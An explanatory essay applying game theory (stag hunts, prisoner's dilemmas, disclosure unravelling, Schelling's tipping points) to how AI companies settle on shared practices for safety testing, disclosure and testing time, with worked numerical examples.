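# Self-fulfilling industry norms in AI development and deployment

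## When an industry practice sustains itself

Before each release, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide how to test the model for dangerous abilities, how much of the results to publish, and how long to keep testing before customers get access. The law leaves much of this to the companies. Where it does, each company has reason to look at what its rivals do, and common practices form. A practice is an industry norm when most firms in the industry follow it and expect the others to follow it.

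The three practices at issue are evaluation, disclosure and testing time. Evaluation is the choice of tests. To check whether a model could help with a cyberattack, one developer may ask it a few dozen written questions, while another hires an outside team to attempt the attack with the model's help. Disclosure is what the public gets to read, usually in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A card can give scores and methods, or just one sentence saying that the model passed. Testing time is how long the testers get, which may be six days or six weeks.

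Suppose the weaker version of each practice prevails, although nearly every firm would prefer the stricter one. It may last because each firm expects the others to keep to it and so does the same, which makes all their expectations correct. Or it may last because it benefits each firm whatever its rivals do, so expectations play no part. The two situations look alike from outside, but a remedy that works in one can be useless in the other.

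### Convention, norm and equilibrium

A shared practice need not begin with an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the usual argument, that most of the interesting cases, including government, involve no historical act of agreement. In the eighteenth century, David Hume gave the example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless they pull together and who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything.

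The philosopher David Lewis defined this idea exactly in his book *Convention* (1969). *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* recounts that he drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on games of pure coordination, in which players care only about matching one another. Lewis's definition, which Bicchieri (2006) quotes in full in *The Rules We Live By*, covers practices such as driving on the right. A regularity in how people act in a recurring situation is a convention when almost everyone conforms to it, almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform, and people rank the possible outcomes in roughly the same way. Almost everyone must also prefer that any further person conform, provided that almost everyone already does. There must be an incompatible alternative regularity for which people would have that same preference if they had settled on it instead.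 All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Industry practice fits the definition only in part, because rival firms do not rank outcomes alike and what happens in one company's testing team is seldom common knowledge in another's. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, offers a looser account that suits firms better. It is based on conditional preferences, meaning that a person prefers to follow a rule if she has certain expectations about other people. These expectations can be empirical (beliefs about what others do) or normative (beliefs about what others think one ought to do, sometimes backed by the threat of a sanction). Bicchieri calls a rule a descriptive norm if empirical expectations are enough to make people follow it, as with a fashion, and a social norm if people need normative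 expectations as well, as with returning favours. A testing schedule that a firm copies from a rival would be a descriptive norm. The schedule is closer to a social norm if the firm keeps to it partly because safety researchers elsewhere would otherwise think badly of the firm.

In Bicchieri's account, each person has her own idea of how many others must comply before she will, and she acts on her belief that enough do, even if that belief is false. The account does not require common knowledge of how many people comply. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it, as long as enough people know the rule and would follow it if they expected others to. This could well be true of a strict testing standard.

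An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Bicchieri describes it as "a set of self-fulfilling prophecies" about one another's actions. Her example is reciprocity. People who expect others to return favours extend trust and get favours in return. Those who expect nothing don't extend trust, so they never see anything that would change their minds.

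A self-fulfilling norm is one that each firm follows because it expects the others to, and would drop if it expected them to drop it. Such a norm is not necessarily good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

### Two developers and one decision

Two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each chooses between full and shortened testing without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below represent how good the outcome is for each firm overall, with A's payoff first in each cell.

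| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A cuts testing short** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both firms test fully, customers trust the products and neither firm falls behind the other, so each gets 4. If both cut testing short, each gets 2. If only one tests fully, it enters the market after its rival has taken it, so it gets 0 and the rival gets 3.

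Start with both testing. A developer that switched to the short version would go from 4 to 3, so neither switches. Now start with both cutting. A developer that switched to full testing would drop from 2 to 0, so again neither moves. The mixed cells do not last, since the lone tester would do better to cut and the lone cutter would do better to test. That leaves two equilibria in which each firm makes a definite choice, and both firms prefer the same one. (There is a third, in which each firm tests with probability 2/3, but any small shift in belief upsets it.)

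A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to test fully. Call that probability *q*. Testing gives A 4 if B also tests fully and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4*q*. Cutting gives A 3 if B tests fully and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Testing is therefore the better choice when 4*q* > 2 + *q*, or *q* > 2/3.

This threshold is high. A developer that sees a 60 percent chance of its rival testing still cuts, because testing is worth 2.4 to it and cutting 2.6. It cuts even though it would prefer that both test, and may know that its rival would prefer that too. The same logic applies with many firms, but the question becomes how many must move before the rest follow.

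Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns a payoff of 4 to a successful stag hunter, 0 to a lone stag hunter and 3 to a hare hunter whatever the other does. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if a player is more than 3/4 confident that the other will do the same. Skyrms also allows the variant in the table, where a hare hunter does slightly better if the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares. Mutual benefit favors hunting stag while personal risk favors hunting hare, and Skyrms concludes that rational players need "a measure of trust" to cooperate on the stag.

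Short testing in this game is not quite a convention in Lewis's sense, because people who follow a convention want others to follow it too, as people who drive on the right want other drivers on the right. A developer that cuts testing would prefer its rival to test, because its own payoff would rise from 2 to 3. It keeps testing short only because it cannot do better by changing alone.

Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but a developer that cuts testing while its rival tests gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the head start wins customers who never leave.

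| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A cuts testing short** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer now gets 5 from cutting and 4 from testing if its rival tests, and 2 from cutting and 0 from testing if its rival cuts. If the rival tests with probability *q*, cutting is worth 2 + 3*q* on average and testing is worth 4*q*. Testing is better only if *q* is greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would gain if all cooperated. Both developers still prefer the 4 they each get when both test to the 2 they each get when both cut, but even a developer that is certain its rival will test gains 1 by cutting.

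In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, there is an equilibrium in which both firms cut and each correctly predicts that the other will. In the stag hunt, each firm cuts because it expects the other to, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each would cut whatever it expected.

### Would the firm change if the others did?

The comparison yields a practical test: a practice is a self-fulfilling norm if a firm would change it once it was sure that the others would change theirs. A firm that would carry on regardless has reasons for the practice that don't depend on what other firms do.

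Bicchieri recommends much the same question in *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of her later book *Norms in the Wild*. People carry umbrellas when it rains and expect their neighbours to, but they would carry them even if nobody else did, so she calls the practice a custom. A visitor to England, by contrast, drives on the left because everyone else does, and would switch if they switched. Observers can't distinguish the two cases just by seeing that expectations and behaviour go together. Residents of Philadelphia, for example, wear warm clothes in winter and expect other residents to, but the expectation doesn't affect what they wear. Likewise, suppose every AI developer runs a short set of tests and predicts that its competitors do the same. This may be a self-fulfilling norm, or developers may keep their tests short because longer ones cost a lot and find little.

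The chapter gives a business example of the interdependent kind. Portfolio managers tend to make similar investments, because nobody can predict the market and a manager who loses money along with everyone else looks less foolish than one who loses it alone. A safety team that adopts its rivals' tests may want similar protection from blame.

The test is hard to run. Bicchieri regards hypothetical questions as less precise than experiments, in which a researcher changes what people expect and watches what they do. Companies' answers are also suspect because "we would test for longer if our rivals did" makes a company look good, and a firm in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say it even if it isn't true. Inaction can mislead in the opposite direction. The developer at 60 percent in the stag hunt does not change its behavior, so a firm that ignores a few hopeful signals from rivals might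 still respond to stronger ones. Researchers therefore have to ask what the firm would do if it were sure its rivals would change.

Whether a practice sustains itself also depends on why people follow it now, however it began. Bicchieri gives the example of open defecation in places without latrines. Each household does what is convenient, regardless of its neighbours. But the decision to switch to latrines does depend on the neighbours, because latrines protect health only if nearly everyone uses them. Similarly, a developer may have skimped on testing at first because it was small and short of staff, regardless of its rivals, and later fail to improve because it would be at a disadvantage if it alone slowed down.

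Whether firms are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma determines which remedies can work. In a stag hunt, credible assurance that the other firm will test fully is enough, and once both do, a firm that cut back would only hurt itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the general point that agreements in coordination games mostly enforce themselves, while those in a prisoner's dilemma need monitoring and enforcement. Assurance gives a firm in a prisoner's dilemma no reason to change, so someone has to change the payoffs. Bicchieri gives a similar example, in which people who learn that fewer of their peers use umbrellas than they had thought have no reason to care.

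### Which game is AI competition?

Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, a two-way choice that can harm others, defection that benefits each actor more whatever the others do, universal restraint that would leave everyone better off, and serious obstacles to enforcement. He argues that AI development meets all five, and in a harsher form than the weapons states have managed to control, partly because outsiders cannot easily verify what a developer is doing and newcomers can enter cheaply. This makes sense, since a developer that holds back alone stands to lose customers and investors, and one that presses on alone gets a lead. Dasdan also notes that development is speeding up even though leading researchers warn of catastrophe and laboratories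 publicly commit to safety, which any optimist has to explain.

His evidence is weaker than his argument. Dasdan calls the paper preliminary and acknowledges that he wrote it with AI assistance. He offers the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as empirical validation, since both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Two armies at war are a poor stand-in for two companies selling software. More importantly, both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt predict escalation when the players expect the worst of each other. Even a long record of everyone cutting corners is therefore not enough by itself to show whether an industry is in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt stuck in its worse equilibrium.

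The opposing case is that developers meet more than once. Skyrms shows how repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and his method applies to the second table above. Suppose that after each release there is a 60 percent chance of another round, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. A developer either always cuts or plays a trigger strategy, testing fully until its rival cuts and then cutting in every later round. Two trigger players get 4 each per round, or 10 in total. Against a trigger player, a developer that always cuts gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for a total of 8. A developer therefore does better with the trigger strategy if its rival uses it too, but against a rival that always cuts, the trigger strategy gets 3 and always cutting gets 5. Both outcomes are equilibria again, and for testing to be the better choice, a developer must think its rival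 is more likely than not to be a trigger player. With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of another round exceeds 1/3. Skyrms cautions that the players have only exchanged one problem of cooperation for another, and they still need to trust each other.

Drawing on the theory of repeated games, Dasdan replies that this sort of cooperation requires patient players, a game without a known end and actions that everyone can observe, conditions he argues AI development doesn't offer. His reply is convincing for testing time, since a hurried week inside a company is hard to see from outside and a trigger strategy depends on players noticing when someone defects. It is less convincing for disclosure, because anyone can read a system card and notice what is missing. Whatever the practice, a developer that believes the next model will settle the race for good should think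 another round unlikely.

Another argument for the stag hunt is that a careless developer can harm itself. Suppose that the 5 counts only commercial gain, and that being the only firm to cut testing brings a one-in-ten chance of a failure that would reduce its payoff by 20. The average payoff falls to 3, and the game is the original stag hunt. The worse the failure would be for the developer, the less likely it has to be to change the game in this way, so people who fear that advanced AI could harm everyone, including its makers, have reason to doubt that racing is always the better choice. But the calculation depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, and a firm that is very confident in its product will still expect a payoff of 5.

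Social norms can also reduce the same number. On Bicchieri's account, people who follow a cooperative norm like mutual cooperation best, mutual defection second, and cheating a cooperator less than either, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game for them. The change is fragile because they may return to their original preferences once they see others defect. Bicchieri cites experiments in which cooperation starts high and falls steeply as soon as some players defect.

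The forum essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* accepts that repeated prisoner's dilemmas resemble stag hunts, but adds that such games usually have several good equilibria, each favouring different players. A large developer might be happy with a standard built on expensive outside audits, while a small one would prefer published self-tests. Developers could all want a stricter standard than the present practice and still fail to get one because they cannot agree on which to adopt.

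Much of the disagreement comes from treating AI competition as a single game. Dasdan asks whether anyone will hold back from developing very powerful systems, where the payoff for continuing alone may well be enormous. Whether to publish test results is a smaller decision, with a smaller payoff for the one firm that refuses. In the two-developer game, the outcome depends on whether a developer that cuts corners alone gets more or less than 4. There is no reason to expect the same answer for evaluation, disclosure and testing time, or for the leading firm and the one trying to catch up.

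## Why one developer's best choice depends on the others

In the stag hunt between two developers, testing fully instead of cutting testing short lowers a firm's payoff by 2 if its rival cuts testing short, but raises it by 1 if its rival tests fully. Expectations can sustain a practice only because each firm's better choice depends on what the other does.

Economists call choices strategic complements when a practice becomes more worthwhile for one firm as others do more of it, and strategic substitutes when it becomes less worthwhile. A self-fulfilling norm requires complements, but complements don't guarantee one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the choices are complements because a rival's testing reduces a firm's loss from full testing from 2 to 1, but the firm is still better off not testing. With substitutes, a firm has more reason to test when its rivals do not, so the industry tends to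 divide into careful and careless firms instead of settling on one practice.

Rivals' conduct can affect a developer's payoff in several ways. Some make strictness a complement, meaning that a developer gains more from being strict when its rivals are strict. Others do the opposite, and still others work only under conditions that people rarely state.

### Customers and investors lost during a delay

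A developer that delays a release for more testing while its competitors do not may lose customers and investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the lost market share as its example of competitive pressure. Some loss of customers is plausible, but how many leave depends on how easily they can switch, and a business that has built its software around one model may not switch over a month's delay. The claim about investors is more speculative.

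*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models when two firms launch products that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can either launch, which reveals whether its product is safe, or beta test and launch in the second period if the test finds nothing wrong. If a launched product proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If only one firm launches in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival enters later.

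Some numbers show how their formulas work. Suppose that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, that the chance of their being unsafe is 55 percent, and that testing always finds out. A safe product earns 1,000 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 1,000 in liability in the period of its launch. Firms that launch together split either sum equally. An early launcher keeps two-thirds of the market against a latecomer. The average payoffs, with A's first, are then:

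| | B waits and tests | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits and tests** | 225, 225 | 150, 200 |
| **A launches now** | 200, 150 | 175, 175 |

If both firms wait, each has a 45 percent chance of earning 500 in the second period, for an expected payoff of 225. Both prefer this to launching together now, which earns each of them 175. But a firm that expects its rival to launch now will launch too, because waiting would earn it only 150. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both launch a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". The game is a stag hunt, and a firm waits only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait. This holds only in a narrow range, when an early launcher keeps between about 61 and 72 percent of the market. Below that range a firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, and above it a firm does better by launching.

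Despite the name, the two equilibria here come from shared liability, not lost customers. Launching early adds 75 to a firm's expected sales in the second period whether its rival launches or waits. But its expected loss in the first period is 100 if it launches alone and 50 if its rival launches too, because each then serves half the market and pays half the liability. If each had to pay the full 1,000 regardless of its share, the expected loss would be 100 even when both launched, and waiting would always be better.

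The prospect of losing customers can push every firm towards early release just as strongly whatever its rivals do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Under this pressure, rivals' caution gives a firm more reason to be cautious only if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. For example, a start-up that has to raise money in the spring might survive if it is level with its rivals but fail if it is a month behind, while a month's lead would bring it little benefit. That is a guess, though a reasonable one for firms that depend on outside investment.

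The advantage of being first is uncertain. Choi and colleagues attribute it partly to the data users generate, which the leader can use to improve its model, and partly to the difficulty of switching once a system has learned a customer's habits. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weaker where learning soon levels off.

### Reputation judged against the average

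The effect of reputation also depends on whether falling behind matters more than getting ahead. Suppose that journalists, customers and safety researchers compare each developer with the industry average. If they add a point of esteem for each week of testing above the average and subtract one for each week below, an extra week earns about a point whatever the rivals do, so the comparison doesn't sustain a norm. It does so only if the audience punishes laggards more than it rewards leaders. A developer that tests for two weeks while the others take six then loses a lot of esteem, whereas one that tests for six weeks while the others take two gains little. The portfolio managers who invest alike to escape blame face this kind of audience. If the audience mainly admires whichever developer is best, testing becomes a substitute, because a developer gains most from being careful when the others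 are not.

It is unclear which of these describes the audience for AI safety. Outsiders also need results they can compare across developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which examines how developers might publish the findings of outside reviewers, suggests that a standard rating could help readers make this comparison if the reviews are similar enough in scope and method. Without a standard rating, six weeks of testing at one company may mean less than two weeks at another, and outsiders can form only an impression of the average across developers.

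### What courts treat as normal care

Courts judge negligence by asking whether a firm took reasonable care, and the usual practice of other firms in the trade is evidence of what is reasonable. Suppose a developer tests a model for two weeks and the model then helps someone commit a large fraud. The developer can cite its competitors in its defence if they also test for two weeks, but the victims can cite them if they test for six. Stricter testing by rivals therefore raises a firm's expected liability for testing less, and a firm that matches them gets most of the legal protection.

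That protection has a limit, which American lawyers trace to *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have let its master hear the forecasts and take shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but the federal appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy without them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some owners had receivers and some did not, so there was no settled custom for the court to overrule.

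The decision weakens the defence of custom most where a better practice is cheap and available, as radio sets were by then. A developer that skipped a test anyone could download and run would struggle to defend itself by saying that its rivals skipped it too, but it would have a better case if the test were expensive and hardly any evaluator could perform it. The legal principle is old and well known, but applying it to AI testing is conjecture. Much of that testing happens in private, which makes a custom harder for either side to prove.

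### Evaluators and methods that firms share

A realistic test of whether a model can break into a company's network takes specialists months to build. Suppose one costs 12 to build, the developers who use it split the cost equally, and each values the results at 4. No developer would commission the test alone. Three developers would break even, and four would each pay 3 and come out ahead. Shared methods also save on training, since an engineer who has learned a common method at one company can use it at the next.

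The saving from shared testing disappears when evaluators run out of capacity. A third-party evaluator with a single team of network specialists cannot serve five developers that all want to release in the same month, and each further client lengthens the queue for the rest. The saving also disappears if whoever pays for a test then publishes it, because every developer would rather wait for another to pay. *Silent Revision* (2026) reports that METR, a third-party evaluator, has catalogued the common elements of developers' safety frameworks. These common elements make shared tests easier to imagine, but they don't show that testing gets cheaper as more firms do it.

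### Why silence should give a firm away

With disclosure, the audience can also draw conclusions from what a firm leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how much an audience can infer this way, and *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) sets out the classical result.

Suppose each developer has run a safety evaluation with a score of 0, 50 or 100, which customers consider equally likely, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing. If all developers stayed silent, customers would expect 50 from each, so a developer with 100 would gain by publishing. Once the developers with 100 published, customers would know that the silent ones had 0 or 50. They would expect 25, so a developer with 50 would gain by publishing too. Only developers with 0 would then stay silent, and customers would infer their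 score from their silence.

Economists call this unravelling. In the classical setting, it leads to the only equilibrium, so a norm of silence cannot sustain itself. Even if developers firmly expect each other to keep quiet, the one with the best results does better by disclosing them.

Vague statements don't help a firm against a sufficiently suspicious reader. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains a result of Milgrom and Roberts in which the buyer always assumes the worst that is consistent with the seller's claim. If a seller advertises petrol with an octane content of "at least 70", this buyer assumes exactly 70. Someone who read system cards this way would take "below our risk threshold" to mean only just below it.

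The argument holds only if several conditions are met at once. Developers must be able to prove any true claim at no cost. Customers must know that the results exist and wonder why they cannot see them. Every developer must also want customers to believe that its model is safer. This last condition could fail where a frightening score for hacking ability also makes a model look capable.

### How silence survives

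Publishing test results takes staff time, and it may help attackers, competitors or opposing lawyers. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a cost stops unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. In the example, a cost of 10 changes nothing, because a developer with a score of 50 keeps 40 after publishing, more than the 25 it could hope for by staying silent.

If the cost rises to 30, the outcome depends on what customers expect. If they think that only developers with 0 stay silent, silence is worth nothing, so a developer with 50 publishes and keeps 20. If they think that developers with 50 also stay silent, silence is worth 25, which is more than 20, so those developers stay silent. Either belief proves correct. A developer with 100 publishes in both cases. At this cost, a norm of silence among developers with 50 is self-fulfilling, because each one's silence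 helps raise customers' estimate of the other silent developers. Both outcomes are possible at any cost between 25 and 50. Above 50, a developer with 50 stays silent whatever customers believe, so changing their beliefs would have no effect on its choice.

Silence can also survive when customers doubt that a firm has anything to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits Dye (1985) with studying a sender who may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose again that publication is free, but that half of all developers never ran the evaluation and customers expect 50 from those. A silent developer is now either untested or hiding a 0, so customers expect 37.5 from it, and a developer with 0 does better by staying silent. If only one developer in ten had skipped the evaluation, customers would expect 12.5 from a silent one. A developer with a bad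 result therefore gains more from silence when fewer others run the evaluation, so weak norms of evaluation can help weak norms of disclosure persist.

The same uncertainty lets a developer disclose only some of its results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* gives the example of a trader who can pass off a long record with some bad returns as a shorter one without them. Likewise, a developer that ran ten tests and disliked four of the results can report the other six as if they were the only tests it ran.

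Finally, customers may draw no conclusion from silence. In an example from *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a diner does not know that restaurants have ratings, so a restaurant that hides its rating leaves his opinion unchanged, and every restaurant below the average prefers to hide it. A customer who has never seen a system card is in the diner's position. Each card that a developer publishes makes customers more likely to look for one from other developers, so a firm's silence can hurt it when its rivals disclose. Even where silence is usual, a customer who knew that the results existed would wonder why a firm with good ones had not shown them.

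Of these channels, the best evidence is for buyers' failure to treat silence as a bad sign. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) reviews studies in which unravelling is incomplete because sellers reveal good information and withhold bad information, and buyers often fail to see what the withholding means. In a 2021 laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues, this happened even when participants switched between the roles of buyer and seller. This evidence comes from outside AI, and a bank's purchasing department, unlike a laboratory participant, can demand test results. But professional readers can make the same mistake. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that if a developer announces only that an outside review took place, people may take the announcement as evidence that the developer's practices are adequate.

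### When others' care makes your own less worthwhile

A hospital choosing an AI model may pay extra for the one least likely to leak patients' records. A careful developer can win such clients when most of its competitors are careless, but when all are careful it gains no advantage and might do better by lowering its price. Safety as a selling point is thus a substitute, and it gives a developer a reason to exceed a weak norm even if no one else does. Choi and colleagues describe Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees who were dissatisfied with OpenAI's handling of safety, as a firm known for its commitment to safety. They also cite a researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure there to "set aside what matters most". A reputation for safety evidently does not remove competitive pressure, and it is unclear whether customers pay enough for safety to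 make a difference.

Firms can also let others do the testing. If one developer discovers and publishes a flaw common to most models, its rivals learn about it without having to find it themselves. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can also learn from a rival's accident. The earlier launch game changes if beta testing catches only three-quarters of unsafe products and an early launcher keeps 60 percent of the market. If the rival waits, a firm gets 170 by launching now and about 105 by waiting. If the rival launches, the firm gets 175 by launching too and 180 by waiting. One firm therefore launches while the other waits, and the one that waits does slightly better.

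Firms free-ride in this way only when their products are similar and their tests are poor. Once a firm can learn more from its own testing than from its rival's experience, it gains nothing by waiting to watch, and in the model a rival's early launch then makes launching early more attractive. Better testing can therefore turn early launches from substitutes into complements and help create a race. The firm that launches first is also experimenting on the public. Choi and colleagues find that neither firm should launch early when the possible harm to society is large and the later period does not count for much more than the earlier one.

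### Competition further down the supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable result about competition, but mostly for firms that buy AI models. The paper considers a single provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Each additional piece of training data prevents fewer accidents than the last.

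Competing agencies spend more on safety in this model than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. It counts that business as a gain, although much of it is a transfer within the industry. With five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, the incentive to reduce accidents is about 2.3 times what it would be under coordination, according to Tsoy's formulas. But additional competitors also reduce each agency's profits, and with them the level of safety it aims for, so a more crowded market is not necessarily safer.

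In Tsoy's model, one agency's safety spending does not depend on what the other agencies spend, so expectations about rivals cannot sustain a norm for that spending. This result comes from an approximation that applies when no agency in the model has enough of an advantage to drive the others out. Each agency does spend less on safety when the provider spends more, but never by enough to reduce total safety.

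Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic correspond to the provider. The provider's safety work benefits every agency, but it negotiates fees with each one separately and recovers only part of that benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would be best even for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but they don't do so because each negotiates alone. The main model has only one provider, so it doesn't include rivalry between frontier developers. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only errors that more data can reduce.

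### Racing for a single prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models frontier developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of those resources go to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

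A simple example shows why the last result can be rational. Suppose that AGI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 30, and that otherwise the winner gains 20. Winning is then worth −5 on average, while a rival's win is worth −15, so a firm that expects someone to build AGI anyway prefers to build it first. If nobody else were racing, the firm would compare −5 with 0 and stay out. Dziuda gives the same reason in an account by her own school, UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

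UChicago Harris also reports that if one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down in response. This makes restraint a strategic complement, but the industry need not have two stable outcomes. If each of two firms matches only half of any slowdown by the other, there is only one pair of speeds at which neither wants to change. A commitment by one firm would slow both while it lasted, but they would drift back to their old speeds once it lapsed. The slowdown would therefore not be a self-fulfilling norm, which would survive without the commitment that started it.

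Researchers disagree about how much a shared danger restrains developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loss from a disaster appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. In the example above, winning is worth 10 more than losing to a rival, however terrible the catastrophe. This holds as long as the rival's deployment would carry the same risk. If a firm's own haste makes disaster more likely, part of the expected loss depends on its choice and no longer cancels. Danger has more influence in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises. In that model, two firms facing a common risk of disaster choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold. Perpetual racing can be sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high,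 and a measured pace is harder to sustain when the firms can't see each other's capabilities.

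## A model with two stable practices

An industry can have two stable practices only if rivals' choices can change what a developer does. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) shows how to check this for a group of any size.

After a hockey stick injured Bruins player Teddy Green's brain in 1969, *Newsweek* looked at why players didn't wear helmets. Some were vain, many believed a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared that opponents would laugh. One player thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Don Awrey was so shaken by Green's injury that he announced he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarks that television viewers in Boston knew he didn't. A column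 in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

We can't tell from that vote which of two games the players are in, because a sensible player could vote for the rule in either. If a helmet slows a player down whatever his opponents wear, he is in a prisoner's dilemma and needs the rule. If he mainly fears ridicule, the fear should fade once most players wear helmets, and he would wear one without a rule if he were sure the others would.

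Schelling calls such situations binary choices with externalities. Each person has two options, and each person's choice affects the others. In his simplest version, everyone is alike, and only the number of people choosing each option matters. He plots the payoff to each option against the number of people choosing one of them, then looks at where the two lines cross.

### Six developers

Six identical developers each choose between full and minimal testing for their next release. Let *n* be the number of the other five that test fully. A developer's payoff is 3 + 3*n* for full testing and 10 + *n* for minimal testing.

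The numbers are invented. A developer that tests fully while nobody else does loses 7 through delay and expense. Each rival that tests fully adds 1 to a developer's payoff, whatever the developer does, because fewer accidents mean more public trust in AI products. The rival adds another 2 if the developer also tests fully, because the two can share the cost of evaluations and fewer customers leave for a faster competitor. The gain from testing fully when *n* rivals do so is therefore 2*n* − 7.

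| Other developers testing fully (*n*) | Full testing pays | Minimal testing pays | Gain from full testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | −7 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | −5 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | +1 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | +3 |

If all six test minimally, each gets 10, and a developer that switched alone would get 3. If all six test fully, each gets 18, and a developer that cut back alone would get 15. Both practices are therefore equilibria, and every developer prefers the one in which all test fully. But a developer that tests minimally gains by switching only if at least four others test fully. Four is the tipping point, the number of firms that must follow a practice before the remaining firms gain by joining.

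No split between the two practices lasts. If three developers test fully, each sees only two others doing so and would rather cut back. If five test fully, the sixth gains 3 by joining them. If four test fully, the two that test minimally see four others doing so and want to join, while the four see only three others and want to stop. The industry moves to full testing if one of the two joins first, but slides back to minimal testing if one of the four drops out first, so a standard that has just reached its tipping point can still collapse.

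Schelling mostly assumes that people can see what the others choose, and he warns that this is often an especially easy case. A developer that must decide without knowing its rivals' choices has to estimate them. The gain from testing thoroughly rises by the same amount with each additional rival that does so, so only the expected number of such rivals matters, and it must exceed 3.5 for the developer to test thoroughly too. If a developer thinks it equally likely that all five rivals will test thoroughly and that only one will, the expected number is three, so it tests minimally.

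### A temporary shock with a lasting effect

Suppose all six developers test fully, and then the cost of full testing rises by 4 for one release, perhaps because outside evaluators are short of staff. Full testing now gives a developer 3*n* − 1, and the gain from it is 2*n* − 11. A developer whose five rivals all test gets 14 from testing and 15 from cutting back, so it cuts back. The other developers face the same choice, and the industry falls to minimal testing, where each gets 10.

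The cost returns to its old level for the next release, so the table applies again. But each developer now sees no rivals testing fully and would lose 7 by being the only one to do so. The old practice does not return, even though the technology, customers and costs are the same as before the shock. This is hysteresis, the persistence of a practice after the conditions that produced it have gone. Schelling describes people in this trap as "everyone waiting for the others to switch".

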